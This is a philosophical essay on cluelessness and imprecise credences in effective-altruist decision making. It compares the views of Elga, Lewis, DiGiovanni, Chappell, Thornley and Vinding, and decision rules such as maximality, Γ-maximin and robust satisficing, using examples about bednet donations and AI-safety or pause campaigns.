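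The remaining repairs are to say either that refusing A commits you to a plan to take B, or that each refusal is rational but refusing both is not. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. After she refuses A, B offers her the same gains and losses as if A had never been offered. He concludes that rationality cannot require her to take B after refusing A but leave B optional if A was never offered.

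But if Sally's earlier refusal makes no difference to what she should do about B, it is harder to see what she does wrong at either step. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga admits that he has "no additional arguments" against people who think so, and only asks them to imagine the case vividly.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Jake Chandler explains why the premise needs more support. Dominance, the principle that you should never choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens, seems to support it but applies only to options available at the same time. Here you choose whether to take A, with B still to come, and then whether to take B, so you never choose between taking both bets and refusing both.

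Chandler also points out that the value of taking A depends on what you will do about B. He therefore limits Elga's principle to cases where you are certain that you will choose rationally later, you know your own state of belief, you are certain it will not change, and you will remember your first choice. At least one rule for imprecise credences, Γ-maximin, passes this slightly easier test. It judges each option by its lowest expected value. With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, you can foresee that after taking A you would also take B, because the pair guarantees $5 while A alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. After refusing A you would also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected value as low as −$7.50. So you compare $5 with nothing and take both bets.

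This is little help to Mogensen and DiGiovanni, because Chandler also proves that maximality and E-admissibility fail even the easier test. Suppose your representor contains one function that is certain of rain and one that is certain of no rain, and you think you are equally likely to take or refuse B. Under the function that is certain of rain, refusing A is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 and taking A is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, so you may refuse A. Under the other function, B loses $10, so you may refuse B too.

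Defenders of maximality can answer that the rule permits refusing both bets but does not require it. Someone who notices that the bets come as a pair can take both without acting against any preference, and DiGiovanni thinks people with imprecise credences can generally avoid sure losses this way. But maximality itself does not require them to do so.

Even if Elga is right that rational credences must be precise, that would not always settle whether a donor should give. He stresses that the same evidence may permit several precise credence functions. Two donors could then read the same studies, arrive at credences of 0.4 and 0.5, and both be rational, although one should keep her money and the other should give it away.

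### Credences that cannot learn

Some defenders of imprecision, including Joyce (2005), hold that someone with no evidence about a claim should have a credence that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Susanna Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013) argues against this with two urns. One contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colours in the other. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn, so every probability function in your representor should make green likelier there. No function can then give green a probability of 1 for the mystery urn, so your credence does not cover the whole range. Leaving out only the endpoints does not solve the problem, because you should also be more confident of drawing green from an urn with 999,999 green marbles and one white marble than from the mystery urn.

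Her other argument concerns learning. Suppose an urn holds either only green marbles or one green marble in every ten, and your credence that they are all green covers the range from 0 to 1. You draw a marble, look at it and put it back. If x is the probability that some function gives to "all green" at the start, its probability after one green draw is

x / (0.1 + 0.9x)

After one green draw, a credence function that starts at 0.5 for "all green" moves to about 0.91. Functions that start at 0 or 1 stay there, and the values in between still fill the range. Each green draw multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten on every function that starts between 0 and 1, but some of them always started low enough that their value is still low. After four billion green draws your credence would still run from 0 to 1, when you ought to be almost certain.

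This argument rules out the widest possible range, with or without its endpoints, but not narrower ones. A range from 0.1 to 0.8, for example, becomes roughly 0.53 to 0.98 after one green draw, and its lower end reaches 0.92 after two. Mogensen's argument requires only one probability function on which Make-A-Wish does better than the bednets, so it does not depend on ranges that can never shrink. Rinard does not defend precise credences either. She thinks a single number is falsely precise, and so is an interval with exact endpoints. She conjectures that no formal description of a person's beliefs can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

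Draws from an urn are unusually good evidence. Gregory Lewis argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that where evidence is scarce, even modest ranges may never shrink enough to matter. Suppose that several studies and then a systematic review all find that bednets increase population growth. The donor's representor may still reasonably include functions on which such studies count for little and the probability of that effect stays below 0.5. She can expect much weaker evidence on whether a larger population makes extinction more likely. If everything she could ever learn would only double the odds, a range from 0.1 to 0.8 would become about 0.18 to 0.89, which is no narrower.

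A defender of imprecision can accept this, since weak evidence arguably should leave people undecided. Lewis objects that under maximality a single probability function can block a comparison that all the others support. He may not know whether the chance of rain is 0.05 or 0.7, but he usually has some sense of which is more reasonable, and a precise estimate uses that impression. People also know only vaguely which functions their representors contain, even though adding or removing one can change the verdict. Lewis concedes that someone who had no idea which functions were more plausible could reasonably decline to compare the options.

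### Fragile estimates and the value of thinking

Lewis agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that it would be glib to make up some numbers for the long-run effects of bednets and carry on. In his account, the donor is troubled because her credence is fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence would probably move it a long way. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads is instead resilient, because no amount of thinking about the coin will change it.

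Lewis uses this to redefine the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. In simple cases, there is no point in investigating and the odds stay even, because nobody will ever work out which small movements of the hand prevent hurricanes. In complex cases, people can hope to improve their guesses. Lewis says his own credence that economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-run future is fragile. He expects an hour, a week or a decade of thought to shift his central estimate but reduce his overall uncertainty only a little.

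A calculation with the bednet formula shows why this matters. Suppose the donor's credence p is 0.5, so that the donation is worth +1. She expects a month of research to leave her at either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. At 0.7 the donation is worth +5. At 0.3 it is worth −3, so she would keep her money and get 0. The expected value of doing the research first is therefore

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5

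compared with 1 for donating at once. The research is worth 1.5 units, minus whatever it costs. If it could only move her to 0.51 or 0.49, she would donate in either case and the research would be worth nothing.

For Lewis, a donor who thinks for five minutes and declares the long-run effects perfectly balanced is mistaken because she has thought too little about the largest part of the question, not because her estimate is precise. If she had no more time, or had already spent a thousand years on it, she should act on the estimate she had. Lewis believes that the Against Malaria Foundation does more good overall than Make-A-Wish. His belief depends mainly on tentative judgements about things like growth in poor countries, and hardly at all on the trials that measured how well bednets work. He thinks effective altruists have spent too much effort on the easier and less important numbers.

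Imprecise credences lead to different advice about research. If p ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, a study that raises the range to between 0.35 and 0.65 still leaves values on both sides of 0.45, so the donor still cannot rank her options. DiGiovanni concludes that if whether a project does more good than harm depends on several questions, and people can make progress on only some of them, answering those may not help. His example is an open letter for a pause in AI development that had nearly 34,000 signatures and might later have 40,000. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 that a pause would reduce existential risk should then slightly favour a pause, if they give the signatories' judgement any weight. Someone with an imprecise credence can take the new signatures into account and still favour neither side.

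Lewis's account therefore depends on whether the questions are tractable. In a footnote, he considers what follows if they are not, or if there is an apparently endless series of considerations that each reverse the sign. He would then treat the long-run effects much as he treats simple cases, with rough indifference. This is a large concession, because the reasons about population do not match each other the way Greaves's hurricane stories do, and rough indifference would let a tiny foreseeable benefit decide between two donations.

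Lewis uses political forecasting to argue that guesses on murky questions are better than nothing. In December 2017 he answered an online question about whether any country besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the European Union or the eurozone before 2019. He said 10 percent without studying any country's politics, and no country scheduled one. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which here sums the squared errors for the two possible answers. Lewis scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while a 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 across all his questions, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. He concludes that precise guesses contain information even when the reasoning behind them is vague, and that guesses about the far future differ from these only in degree.

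### Greaves and MacAskill on reasonable numbers

By 2021 Greaves was defending a view that relies on such guesses. She and MacAskill argued for strong longtermism, roughly the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are near-best for the far future. Their paper later became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). One section of the 2021 version replies to several worries about cluelessness.

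Greaves and MacAskill treat unawareness much like ordinary ignorance, which DiGiovanni challenges by distinguishing uncertainty from unawareness. There may be excellent options that nobody has thought of, but Greaves and MacAskill think this does not make people's assessments of the known options irrational. They accept that unawareness should influence estimates, and believe their own are reasonable after allowing for it.

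They have "some sympathy" with the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary. Their answer is that a set of numbers can be unreasonable even if nobody has a watertight argument against it. They describe what someone might have to believe in order to think that spending on AI safety does less good than bednets: that only 10¹⁴ people will ever live in the future, that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 0.001 percent, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would remove only 0.001 percent of that chance. The billion dollars would then save

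10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁴ lives

or 0.001 lives for every $100. Greaves and MacAskill find this combination unreasonable, but they acknowledge that the issue is contentious and ask for more research on the numbers.

They give a similar answer about imprecision. They take no position on whether rational people may or must have imprecise credences, but say that no reasonable representor would contain a function as pessimistic as the one above. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that no reasonable person would hold those numbers as precise credences. They accept that if reasonable representors did contain such functions, strong longtermism would at least not be determinately true.

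Some people also prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, as many do when betting on Ellsberg's urn, and might favour bednets for that reason. Greaves and MacAskill regard this preference as irrational. They add that an altruist who had it should want less uncertainty about how the world will go, rather than about how much difference she makes. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and spending money to reduce it need not make it more uncertain.

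The numerical example estimates how much good the spending does, but it multiplies only positive numbers, so it does not address the possibility that the spending does harm. Mogensen's third premise and DiGiovanni's table both concern functions on which the favoured option comes out worse. On this point, Greaves and MacAskill mainly say that it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. A clueless person makes a different claim, that she cannot tell how the chances and sizes of success and failure compare. At the end of the paper, they list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with their cost-effectiveness figures and the worry about basing decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

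### A hard question or a hopeless one

Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, thinks cluelessness resembles radical scepticism. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, posted during the forum's August 2026 event, he notes that nobody can argue a determined sceptic into believing in the past or the external world. Most philosophers believe in both anyway. Fallibilists hold that a belief can be reasonable even though it might be mistaken, and Chappell wants to apply this view to beliefs about long-run effects.

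Chappell distinguishes finding a question very hard from being clueless about it. Someone who finds a question very hard has no answer yet and cannot predict where more investigation would lead, but remains open to finding out. Cluelessness, as he defines it, is the much stronger claim that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate. He thinks the usual examples show only that the questions are hard, and that it is far too early to give up on them.

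A position between these two is possible. DiGiovanni's premises concern how coarse our understanding is now, so a person can accept them and hope that it will improve. But she would still have no impartial preference today, when she has to decide where to give.

Chappell's main objection is that people confuse how someone could arrive at a credence with which credence the evidence supports. The evidence may support a precise credence even if nobody can describe a reliable way of finding it. He also takes some verdicts to be more certain than any argument against them. For example, he is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be impartially worse in prospect than he is that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

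A commenter answered by inventing "Anti-Richard", who agrees with Chappell about every relevant consideration but judges that a nuclear war would be good, since the survivors might become more peaceful or human extinction might make room for aliens with better values. The commenter asked why anyone, including Chappell, should trust either judgment more than the other, or more than a coin toss. Chappell replied that one could ask the same about people who expect the future to be unlike the past. He said no neutral procedure settles such disputes, so people have to judge the credibility of the claims themselves.

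This is a good reply to a general demand for proof, but it is less reassuring about donors' choices, because almost nobody sides with Anti-Richard, while careful people do disagree about population growth and AI pauses. Chappell partly grants this. He says that the expected value is a "judgment call" when there are many considerations and he is unsure how to weigh them, as with the claim that clearing forests for factory farms reduces insect suffering.

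Chappell offers the principle, as a guide to such judgements, that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. The commenter pointed out that humanity's visible effects include enormous harm to farmed animals, and that Chappell does not conclude that human extinction would be good. So the principle can only be one of many considerations that someone still has to weigh.

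Chappell also argues against DiGiovanni's normative premise, which concerns what an idealised version of ourselves would prefer, borrowing an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you cannot rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, and still cannot when $20 is added to either. Two closed bags each contain a ticket for one of the holidays, and the right-hand bag also contains $20. Hare argues that you should take the right-hand bag, even though you know you would have no preference once you saw the tickets. If he is right, one option can be better in prospect even if you don't expect a better-informed self to prefer it. But the example assumes you have no more reason to expect the Alpine ticket in one bag than in the other. This makes it a case of simple cluelessness, so it does not show that a small bonus should decide between options when specific reasons favour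 each.

### Choosing a number for no reason

In *Should you go with your best guess?* (January 2025), DiGiovanni argues that the problem with precise credences is that they are arbitrary, not that they are difficult to work out. "You pick one precise credence over many others for no reason," he wrote in a discussion below the notice of the 2026 competition, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* (2026).

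His example in the essay is someone who wants to know whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. A pause might give safety researchers and political institutions time to catch up. It might also come too early for the research to be useful, or let less scrupulous developers gain ground. After long thought, she finds neither case stronger, but she doesn't find them equally strong either. If forced to guess, she would say that a pause reduces the risk, but the guess feels so arbitrary that she wonders why she needs one. DiGiovanni thinks that when people ask whether one thing is more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely, "none of the above" should sometimes be an acceptable answer.

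Lewis would tell her to average the probabilities, giving more weight to those that seem more reasonable. DiGiovanni replies that her impressions about the weights conflict too. There is also more than one way to weight everything equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause helps only if two independent things happen, and that her credence in each ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Her credence that both happen then ranges from 0.04 to 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. If she instead takes the midpoint of each range first and multiplies them, she gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nothing in her evidence favours one method over the other.

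The forced guess may be better than any other single number, but that does not make it better than a range, since nobody is forcing her to name a number. She has to act, but she can choose on other moral grounds, and her choice then need not reveal a hidden credence.

DiGiovanni also denies that forecasting tournaments settle the matter. Precise forecasts beat random ones, but this does not count against a person who gives a range, because she is not picking a random number from within it. He grants that precise forecasts of political events capture information that very wide ranges would lose. But the far future has few precedents, and there the result can depend on a difference in the third decimal place of a probability, or beyond. Nobody knows how much of a forecaster's skill carries over to such questions. Defenders of precision also cannot simply say that it leads to better decisions.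 If a better decision is one with higher expected value, calculating that value already requires choosing a probability function.

One reply is that ranges are arbitrary too. Someone who cannot justify 0.55 probably cannot justify a range from exactly 0.4 to exactly 0.7. DiGiovanni admits this and says that the boundaries are vague and no formal model captures them perfectly. He still thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some choices arbitrarily doesn't justify making all of them arbitrarily.

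In the exchange that Tremlett and Aldred hosted, a reader called Arepo argued to DiGiovanni that every belief eventually depends on something for which the believer has no further reason, so the lack of one cannot be a special objection to credences. Arepo added that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions, and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. Michael Dickens made a similar argument in an essay that reached the judges' shortlist, as Aldred and Tremlett report. DiGiovanni answers, as in the sandwich example, that the arbitrary choices matter only where they change the verdict. The 2025 essay leaves open whether they do so for choices about the far future, a question he took up only in his later posts on unawareness.

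### What would decide between them

The two sides are closer than the talk of exact numbers suggests. The bednet donor only needs to know whether her credence is above 0.45, not whether it is 0.51 or 0.52. Lewis and Chappell can give up the exact figure and still hold that she is entitled to a view on whether her credence is above that threshold, while DiGiovanni can allow precise-looking estimates in daily life and still deny that she is entitled to one. For a given pair of options, one could ask several careful people to fill in the missing details as they find reasonable. If their estimates all fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice of a number hardly matters. Otherwise, a defender of best estimates has to explain why the donor should trust her own way of filling in the details.

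It would also help to know how quickly guesses about remote effects become better than chance. Philip Trammell, whom Lewis quotes, suggests that guesses about any question are no better than random until someone has thought about it for a certain time, which might be a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Lewis thinks political forecasting is evidence that the time is short. Researchers could compare quick guesses with slow ones on questions that take decades to resolve, although records of long-range forecasts are thin and none reaches the far future.

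Lewis predicts that research on questions such as the long-run value of economic growth will improve people's estimates. If researchers who start with opposite views converge as they learn more, "fragile" was a good description of their credences, though they might agree only because they share a bias. If their estimates keep changing sign after years of work, the advice to keep investigating becomes hard to distinguish from having no answer.

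No study can settle whether it is rational to leave two options unranked, or to refuse both of Elga's bets. But people who find that refusal absurd do not have to adopt precise credences. They could keep a range of credences and replace the maximality rule with one that gives more guidance, such as Γ-maximin. Under Chandler's conditions, someone who follows Γ-maximin accepts at least one of the bets.

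## Rules that draw more from imprecise credences

A person can accept that her credences are imprecise and still reject the maximality rule. Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor. Short of unanimity, it makes no difference how many functions favour an option or by how much. Critics think that a rational person would use this information, and that some of the apparent cluelessness therefore comes from the decision rule rather than the evidence.

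The best-known alternatives to maximality are E-admissibility and the worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast with it in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the representor is closed and convex (roughly, it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members), all three rules exclude an option when some alternative does better on every function. The rules differ only when the functions disagree, as they do in the invented AI example. There, safety work inside a company (A) is worth +10 on the first function and −8 on the second, campaigning for a pause (B) is worth −8 and +10, and doing neither (C) is worth 0 on both.

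### What a coin toss adds

E-admissibility excludes C because C is not best on either function. Mogensen objected that neither A nor B alone is enough to exclude C. Elliott Thornley's winning essay in the EA Forum competition offers an answer that even supporters of maximality have reason to accept.

Thornley imagines someone so clueless about a claim X that her credence in it ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. She can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. The certain option is not best at any credence in this range, because one of the two bets always saves at least 50 lives in expectation. Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose the certain option if only the consequences matter. But on DiGiovanni's normative premise, she cannot justify preferring either bet to the certain option, since each bet saves less than one life in expectation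 at some credences in the range. Thornley takes this as evidence against the premise.

His other argument grants the premise. The person can toss a fair coin, then bet on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. If p is the probability of X, this plan is worth

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100 × (1 − p) = 50 lives

whatever p is. It beats the certain option on every function, so under maximality she should prefer it. Howard Raiffa used a coin in the same way in 1961, to turn a bet on an urn of unknown composition into an even chance.

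In the AI example, tossing a coin between A and B is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1 on function 1, and the same on function 2. C is worth 0 on both, so once the toss is available, maximality excludes C as well.

In general, if an option is not best on any function, some random mixture of the other options beats it on every function. This theorem holds when there are finitely many options to mix and the representor is closed and convex. To see why convexity matters, suppose C were instead worth +2 on both functions. It would still be best on neither, but no mixture of A and B would beat it on both, since a fair toss is worth only 1 and any other odds do worse than that on one function. A convex representor would also contain the function halfway between the two, on which A and B are each worth 1 and C is best. The theorem is why Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise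 Probabilities*, can say that maximality and E-admissibility coincide once people may randomise.

Thornley proposes a choice rule with two parts:

1. It is impermissible to choose an action that does not have the highest expected value on any function in the representor.
2. It is permissible to choose an action that alone has the highest expected value on some function.

The second part follows from DiGiovanni's standard. If A alone is best on function 1, every other option is worse on that function, and so is every mixture that includes another option. No alternative therefore beats A on all the functions, so nobody can justify an impartial preference for something else. The rule leaves open the status of actions that tie for best but are never the single best option on any function.

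Thornley concludes that clueless people are almost back where they began, because they should pick some probability function and maximise expected value on it. In reply to a reader, he conceded that this may overstate the similarity to precise Bayesianism. A precise Bayesian uses the same function for every decision, while Thornley's rule allows a different function for each, so someone who follows E-admissibility can still refuse both of Elga's bets.

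### Doubts about Thornley's rule

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought the argument was neat but that being best on one function is very weak support for an action. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such a weak recommendation override other plausible moral views. If common-sense morality strongly favours an action that is not best on any function, Clifton thinks that action should at least be permissible. Thornley agrees that it can be, once other moral theories count too. His rule covers only impartial consequentialism, under which it is also wrong to refuse to push someone in front of a trolley to save five others.

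It may also be hard to tell which actions the rule forbids. Thornley tests this by comparing an action with its closest alternatives. A $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, for example, is best on some function only if further reflection on the present evidence could lead one to favour $5 over both $4.99 and $5.01, and it is hard to see how it could. A reader replied that the same is true of giving $5 to any charity. Thornley answered that extreme actions, such as giving away all one's money, can pass the test, though even these may fail if one counts each possible millisecond of the transfer as a separate action.

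Another reader pointed out that an action can fail to beat its neighbours because it ties with them, while the rule forbids only actions that are strictly worse than some alternative on every function. Thornley accepted the correction and asked instead whether reflection could lead a person to judge an action at least joint best of all those available, which he admitted is much harder to answer. A person can more easily find a permissible action by choosing whatever is best on the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers, but Lewis would have told her to do that anyway.

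Clifton also doubts that an agent must prefer the coin toss to C. Before the toss, the plan is worth +1 on both functions. But heads leaves the agent with A and tails leaves her with B, and she prefers neither to C. She therefore knows in advance that she will stop preferring the plan to C once the coin lands.

Thornley himself points out a stranger consequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effects of A and B are a hundred times as large, so that each is worth +1,000 on one function and −800 on the other. Add an option D that is worth −1 on both functions, which makes it clearly worse than C. A lottery with a 98 percent chance of D and a 1 percent chance each of A and B is worth

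0.98 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 800 = +1.02

on both functions. She should therefore prefer it to C, although it will almost certainly give her something worse than C.

One way to avoid these results is to add functions to the representor on which the coin is linked to the facts. If heads comes up only when A would do harm, and tails only when B would, the toss in the original example is worth −8, so it no longer beats C on every function. Thornley objects that such functions are hard to justify, since no amount of reflection would convince anyone that a coin is connected to the matter. He also stresses that his rule never requires anyone to toss a coin. The toss serves only to show that C is a bad choice, and she can then choose A or B without tossing it.

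This defence works if an action can be impermissible because of an alternative the person does not have in mind. One reader denied that it can. Thornley asks us to imagine someone who remembers once finding an option that beat B on every function, but has forgotten what it was. Choosing B still seems wrong. The reader shared this intuition but was not sure how far to trust it. The case for excluding C is stronger than this dispute suggests, because anyone who has read the argument knows about the coin. For complicated real choices, though, the mixture that beats an option might spread its chances over so many actions that nobody could write it down.

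### Preference by degrees

Magnus Vinding shares Lewis's complaint that under maximality a single credence function can block a preference. Suppose the bednet donor's credence that the indirect effects are good ranges from 0.44 to 0.9. Her donation is then worth between −0.2 and +9, and under maximality she has no preference between giving and not giving, even though nearly all of that range favours giving. If a trivial piece of evidence raises the lower end of her credence to 0.46, the donation is worth at least +0.2 and she should prefer to give. In Vinding's starkest example, an action's expected effect on a group facing lifelong torture ranges from adding a nanosecond of it to preventing all of it, and maximality still permits doing nothing.

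These jumps are especially awkward because DiGiovanni and Clifton agree that the boundaries of a representor are vague. If nobody can say whether the lower end is 0.44 or 0.46, it is also unclear whether the donor has a preference. Vinding accepts that unanimity may be enough for a full preference, but he thinks a person can still have some impartial reason to favour an option without it. He suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree.

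His illustration uses the range of each option's expected values. Let M be the midpoint of the range and h half its width. If neither option beats the other on every function, the degree to which A is favoured over C is

(M_A − M_C) / (h_A + h_C)

A's values run from −8 to +10, so its midpoint is 1 and its half-width is 9. C's midpoint and half-width are both 0. A is therefore favoured over C to degree 1/9, on a scale from −1 to 1. B is favoured over C to the same degree, and neither A nor B is favoured over the other. Vinding counts an option as fully favoured if it is better on every function.

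Small improvements now make a difference. The company job with better conditions, A⁺, is worth +11 and −7. Its midpoint is therefore 2, and it is favoured over B to degree (2 − 1)/18 = 1/18. In the altered bednet example, the donation is favoured to degree 4.4/4.6, or about 0.96, before the new evidence and fully after it.

A critic in the comments replied that the functions in a representor are just the different ways of completing what a person believes. On this view, no function is an outlier, and a majority of functions carries no extra weight. If the functions disagree, her information does not settle the question, and a rule that settles it anyway must be adding something beyond that information. Vinding answered that people who can tell plausible functions from implausible ones can probably make finer distinctions too. That is reasonable, but his formula depends only on the two ends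 of each range, so it does not use any finer distinctions.

A judge raised the more technical objection that the measure violates independence, the principle that a comparison should not change when the same thing is added to both options. An example from the exchange has four functions, two new options, here called F and G, and a shared background Z, such as events in a distant galaxy that neither option affects. Z has expected values of −1, −1, +1 and +1 under the four functions.

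| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| F + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| G + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the background, F is favoured over G to degree 1/2. With it, G is favoured over F to degree 1/2, even though the difference between the options on each function is the same.

Vinding agrees that it would be highly implausible for a shared background to change which of two *outcomes* is better, but he thinks it may matter when comparing options in advance. If people should judge an option by the range of total value they can expect, then Z matters because it widens or shifts that range differently for F and G. He adds that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that maximality's own implications are worse.

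The objection is more damaging for impartial altruists than this reply implies. Before she could compare two charities, a donor would have to estimate almost everything in the universe, since almost all of it is background to her donation. Measuring everything relative to inaction does not remove the problem, because a different baseline can give a different answer. In the AI example, A is favoured over C to degree 1/9 if the baseline is doing neither, but only to degree 1/27 if it is campaigning for a pause.

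The judge suggested using the midpoint of the *differences* between two options instead. Shared background then cancels out, and F and G rank equally in both versions. But this rule can rank options in a circle. For example, three options might be worth (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) on three functions. The differences between the first and second are 2, −1 and −1, with a midpoint of +0.5, so the rule favours the first. It likewise favours the second over the third and the third over the first. The judge was not sure that preferences by degrees have to avoid such circles, but someone who has to choose one of the three would still need another rule.

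DiGiovanni worries that when he tries to weigh the total consequences of two actions, he sees no reason to think the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end, or nearer. Suppose the lower end of A's range could reasonably be anywhere from −12 to −6, and the upper end anywhere from 7 to 13. The degree to which A is favoured over C then runs from −5/19 to +7/19, so even its sign is unclear. Vinding replies that vagueness will block fewer comparisons under his approach than under maximality, especially between the strategies that seem best and those that seem worst. He thinks his approach leaves room to favour research and building up flexible resources. He may be right, but that depends on evidence about particular strategies that the formula cannot provide.

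### Caution and optimism

Γ-maximin is a simpler rule that also avoids the need for unanimity. A and B are each worth −8 at worst and C is worth 0, so the rule requires C. Mogensen objects that this is too pessimistic to be a requirement of reason, and he reports another problem that Brian Weatherson identified. Someone who follows the rule can prefer one option now while knowing that she will prefer the other whatever she learns.

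For example, the coin toss has a lowest expected value of +1, so under Γ-maximin she prefers it to C. But if she sees the coin land heads, she faces A, whose lowest expected value is −8, and prefers C, as she also does if it lands tails and she faces B. She would therefore give up as much as one unit of value to commit to the toss before seeing the coin, though looking at it is free. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele found that Γ-maximin can require people to give up value to avoid free information in cases where maximality merely permits it.

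Caution does not always favour holding back, either. C has a guaranteed value of 0 only because the example measures everything relative to doing neither. Suppose that the world is going to be 20 units worse on function 1 whatever the person does. A is then worth −10 and −8, B is worth −28 and +10, and C is worth −20 and 0. A now has the highest minimum. So Γ-maximin also violates independence, and a cautious altruist who cares about the total state of the world may have to work for the AI company.

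A more flexible rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight w to an option's highest expected value and 1 − w to its lowest. For A this comes to

10w − 8(1 − w) = 18w − 8

which is positive if w is above 4/9. An optimist with a weight above 4/9 chooses A or B, and a pessimist with a lower one chooses C. Nothing in the evidence determines w. If w is exactly 1/2, the rule ranks options by their midpoints, just as Vinding's formula does.

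Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that both of these rules give too much weight to the most extreme functions. Two climate policies might do equally well on the most optimistic function and equally badly on the most pessimistic, while one does much better on every function in between. The Hurwicz rule ranks them as equal, and would favour the other policy if it had even a slight advantage at the extremes. Vinding's formula has the same weakness. If an action's value is +10 on nine functions and −30 on one, the midpoint is −10 and the formula favours doing nothing. Vinding objects to maximality because one outlying function can block a preference, but under his own formula one such function can reverse a preference. He suggests that a better measure would account for how well supported each function is, and leaves this for further research.

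### Good enough on most functions

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a rule that does count the functions in between. It comes from engineers and policy analysts who plan under deep uncertainty, especially Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. These analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of the runs, rather than the best policy for their most likely forecast. In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two, using 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. They found that the combination can do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differ and the new technologies become cheaper or better understood as more people adopt them.

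For imprecise credences, the rule is to choose the option whose expected value is satisfactory on the largest share of the functions in the representor. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust satisficing and compare it to approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. Martin Starr's older domain criterion counts only the functions on which an option is *best*, as in an election where each voter names one candidate.

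The comparison helps explain why "good enough" might be a better standard than "best". Suppose 60 percent of the functions rank a combination of tax and subsidy first, and 40 percent rank the tax alone first. Under Starr's rule, the combination wins. But if the combination is split into two versions, one with a slightly larger subsidy, and each ranks first on 30 percent of the functions, the tax wins with 40 percent, even though 60 percent of the functions still rank both versions above it. Under robust satisficing, most functions that count one version as satisfactory will also count the other, so splitting an option costs it little support.

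In the AI example, the verdict depends on the threshold. If an expected value of 0 is satisfactory, C passes on both functions and A and B pass on one each, so the rule favors C. If the threshold is +5, A and B pass on one function each and C passes on neither. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from Lempert's group on how to set the threshold. They add that the rule may need other principles to stop people from choosing a satisfactory option when another is better on every function.

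They are more concerned about what it means for an option to do well on *more* functions. A representor usually contains infinitely many functions, so this requires a measure of how large different parts of it are. If the measure represents how likely each function is to be the correct one, the person has a precise credence after all. With a weight of 1/2 on each function in the AI example, A is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, and she can maximise expected value.

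Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer based on Joyce's view that no function in the representor is the correct one, because the right response to thin evidence is the whole set. A measure over the set would then show how much of the set supports an option, without assigning any function a probability of being true. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this is, and people who describe the probabilities as "unknown" cannot use it, since that word implies there is a correct function to know. Even if the answer succeeds, someone still has to choose a measure, and the evidence was too thin to justify weighting the possibilities. Experience cannot settle whether the rule works for long-term policy either, because the analysts developed their methods only around the turn of the millennium and nobody has seen the long-run results.

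### Guidance and its price

The rules differ on C and on whether a small improvement to one option, such as A⁺, can settle the choice between that option and B.

| Rule | Verdict on A, B and C | Is A⁺ favoured over B? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | All permissible (C is not, once the coin toss is available) | No | One function can block a preference |
| E-admissibility | A and B permissible | No | An option can qualify on one function and be terrible on the rest |
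| Vinding's midpoints | A and B each favoured over C to degree 1/9 | Yes, to degree 1/18 | Shared background can reverse the ranking |
| Γ-maximin | C required | Yes | Extreme pessimism; paying to avoid free information |
| Hurwicz | A or B if w is above 4/9, C if it is below | Yes | The evidence does not determine w |
| Robust satisficing | C if the threshold is 0, A or B if it is +5 | Not at either threshold | The threshold and the measure are both open to choice |

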